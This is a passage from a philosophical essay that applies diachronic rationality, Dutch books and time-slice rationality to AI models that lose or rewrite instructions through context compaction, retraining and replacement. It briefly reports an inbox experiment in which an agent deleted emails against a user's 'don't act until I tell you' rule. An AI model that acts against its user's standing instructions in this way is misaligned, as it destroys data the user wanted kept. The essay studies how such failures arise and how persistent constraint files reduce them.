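Each version considers its bet fair, and neither bet alone guarantees a loss. If both versions trade on one account, its owner loses 20 cents whatever happens. If two customers each run one version on a separate account, one customer gains 40 cents and the other loses 60. The trader still makes 20 cents, but neither customer was certain to lose.

The owner of a shared account could avoid the loss by having the two versions trade with each other first. At a price of 50 cents, each would expect to gain 10 cents, and the account as a whole would neither gain nor lose. The owner could also average the two credences and have both versions quote 50 cents to outsiders. Miller objects to such compromises because they assume that the two sides' errors exactly cancel. Averaging protects the owner from this trader, but if one version is right, it makes that version's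 prices worse.

The owner could also lose 20 cents through bad luck, as Gallow's agent did, if new evidence raised the credence from 0.4 to 0.6 between the trades. But a trader who can query both versions beforehand can plan the loss using only information that the owner could also have found out.

*Rationality and Synchronic Identity* argues that there are far more agents than we usually suppose, and that which of them to evaluate depends on the purpose of the evaluation. On this view, we don't need to decide first whether the two versions are one agent or two. To find out whether a trader can take the company's money, we should look at everything that trades on the company's account, and to find out whether someone has broken the user's rule about emails, we should look at everything that acts for the user.

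### Momentary states and norms across time

Schwarz rejected the view that only your present state of mind matters to what is rational for you, but Hedden defends a version of it called time-slice rationality. He adds that you should give your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes no special authority, and treat them like beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans and destroys a traveller's body in New York and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller, but Hedden argues that we can know what each should believe without settling this, as long as we know what evidence each has. The same reasoning would apply to two copies of an AI system that start from the same memory and then read different documents.

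Hedden describes a diachronic Dutch book as a prisoner's dilemma between two stages of one person. In the weather example, after a forecast of rain, the afternoon and evening selves each want to trade but wish the other wouldn't. When both trade, both think the result is worse than if neither had. Hedden doesn't think the prisoners need be irrational, so he sees no irrationality here. One could object that the prisoners care only about themselves, whereas the two stages want the same person to do well. Hedden replies that the stages lose because their beliefs differ. But the couple with the joint account also want the same thing, and they would have good reason to agree on their bets beforehand even if neither had to change their mind about the weather.

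Carr replies in *Don't Stop Believing* that time-slice rationality permits people to throw away evidence. In one example, a man with firm views on whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that contradicts them, and then every trace of it vanishes from his mind. His beliefs may fit the evidence he still has at each moment, but Carr considers him a standard example of irrationality. In another example, a woman's beliefs are all replaced at random every minute. Asked where she is from, she would say Orlando, then Paris a minute later, then Guelph. At any moment her beliefs are consistent with one another, but she is clearly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs.

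A defender of time-slice rationality can say that forgetting is unfortunate but not irrational, since nobody can decide to remember. Carr replies that someone may also be unable to stop believing a contradiction, and that this doesn't make the belief ideal. Norms can still guide an agent that falls short of the ideal, just as a driver who gets a speeding ticket must then pay it. Carr suggests that an agent should be coherent both over time and at each moment, or, if that is impossible, coherent at each moment.

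Carr and Hedden may therefore both advise an agent that has already lost an instruction to make the best of the evidence it still has. They disagree about whether its reasoning has gone wrong. Carr repeats Schwarz's analogy of designing a robot to gather information in an unknown environment. We would program the robot to change its beliefs only in response to new evidence, because it would then end up with more information. Hedden can agree that this is good design, since a robot that keeps its data has better evidence at every later moment.

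Podgorski (2016) instead argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that norms across time apply to processes, such as reasoning, rather than to states. This view fits compaction well because an agent may respond perfectly to a defective summary, in which case the fault lies in the process that produced the summary.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that applies across time, which requires an agent to fill in the details of its partial plans. The agent that sent the film titles did fill in the details of its plan, but incorrectly. Such a norm is useful only if the agent keeps enough of the original request to know what the plan was for.

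### Why retraining isn't conditioning

Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that its new credences will match its old conditional credences, and the training may change its views on other subjects. Kimi K2.6, for example, became more likely to endorse causal decision theory after training on prisoner's dilemmas.

Replacing a model can also lose information and still be worthwhile. Carr describes a trade in which you give up your credences on some topic and receive those of someone better informed. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You learn that it landed heads, and a colleague learns whether it is fair. If you swap your credences for hers, you will forget how the coin landed. Keeping your credences has an expected Brier score of 0.48, summed over the four combinations of coin type and result, and swapping has one of 0.275, so you should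 expect swapping to make you more accurate. If the coin had landed tails, you would have learned more about whether it was fair, and you should have kept your credences.

A rule that only conditions on new evidence would not let you trade some of your knowledge for other knowledge, because the trade requires forgetting. Carr suggests that a defender of norms across time could either reject such trades or adopt a more liberal norm, under which credences may change only to maximize their expected accuracy. A company faces the same choice when it replaces a model that knows a project well with one that knows more about the world. It can reduce the loss by giving the new model the old one's records, but the new model may interpret them differently.

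An old version may also have views about its replacement. Miller shows that two agents on one account can be open to a Dutch book even if they agree, provided that one believes they disagree. Suppose the old version has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and is 75% confident that its replacement will have 0.4. Otherwise it expects the replacement to have 0.6. It buys a $1 ticket on the claim for 60 cents and makes a side bet on the replacement's credence, which it considers fair. The replacement later sells the ticket at its own price. In cents, the account's results are:

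| | Replacement has 0.4 | Replacement has 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version buys the ticket | −60 | −60 |
| Side bet on the replacement | +10 | −30 |
| Replacement sells the ticket | +40 | +60 |
| Total | −10 | −30 |

The old version's credence is 0.6, but it expects its replacement's credence to average 0.45, so it violates the martingale property. This might still be reasonable. Hedden gives the example of someone who knows that he will be drunk tonight and will then think he can drive safely. He shouldn't believe now that he will be able to drive safely. Likewise, a model that expects retraining to make it less accurate has no reason to adopt its replacement's credences in advance. The owner can prevent the loss by closing the old version's positions before the change, or by forbidding the replacement to sell them below a set price.

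Keeping the old version as a check doesn't tell the owner which of the two is wrong when they disagree. Miller compares disagreements between equally trusted people to Byzantine failures in computer science, in which a faulty part of a system reports arbitrary values and nothing detects the fault. Two versions that disagree can't be settled by majority vote. A third version would break the tie, but if it shared most of its training with one of the others, it might share that version's mistakes. Scoring both versions against real outcomes would be a better test.

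### Instructions that survive a reset

Wang and colleagues also tested a way to preserve the user's constraints without relying on the summarizer. A separate program extracts the constraints into a list and adds it to the context after each compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of task they tested, whereas the ordinary summarizers they evaluated preserved 17% on average. Models then acted as the constraints required between 93% and 96% of the time. Asking the summarizer to take special care over constraints worked less well, preserving fewer than 40% in long chats.

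Written instructions of this kind can serve as a commitment. The person who writes them practises policy selection, and the model can go on updating its beliefs as long as it does what they prescribe. Suppose a file outside the model instructs it to pay Omega on tails, and the model obeys with probability f each time. Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the whole system once, including the file. The policy is then worth

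0.5 × f × 10,000 − 0.5 × f × 100 = 4,950 × f

A file that the model always follows secures the full $4,950. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 87% of sessions after the experimenters repeated the instruction. If the model followed the file at that rate, the file would be worth about $4,307. The file imposes no penalty, unlike the contract with a third party, so its value depends entirely on whether the model follows it and whether it stays unchanged after Omega's forecast.

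If the instruction is wrong, the model keeps making the same mistake. For example, whoever wrote the file may have underestimated how common frauds are, and paying loses money on average if fewer than about 2% of games are genuine. A model might detect the frauds during a long session, but a reset would erase that information and leave the instruction in place.

The author could let the model make exceptions, but some would destroy the commitment. If the model may refuse whenever paying seems pointless, it will refuse every time the coin lands tails, and Omega will foresee this. The author could instead tell it to stop paying if records show that fewer than 2% of games are genuine. This condition depends on how common frauds are, not on how the latest coin landed, so it leaves the commitment to genuine games intact. The records would also have to survive resets. The author could also revise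 the file between games, but not between a coin landing tails and the model paying.

The user with the inbox needs a similar arrangement. "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying once the user gives permission, so a file that preserves the rule must also record any permission. If the file omits a permission, the agent will ask an unnecessary question, but if it records one the user never gave, the agent may delete emails the user wanted to keep.
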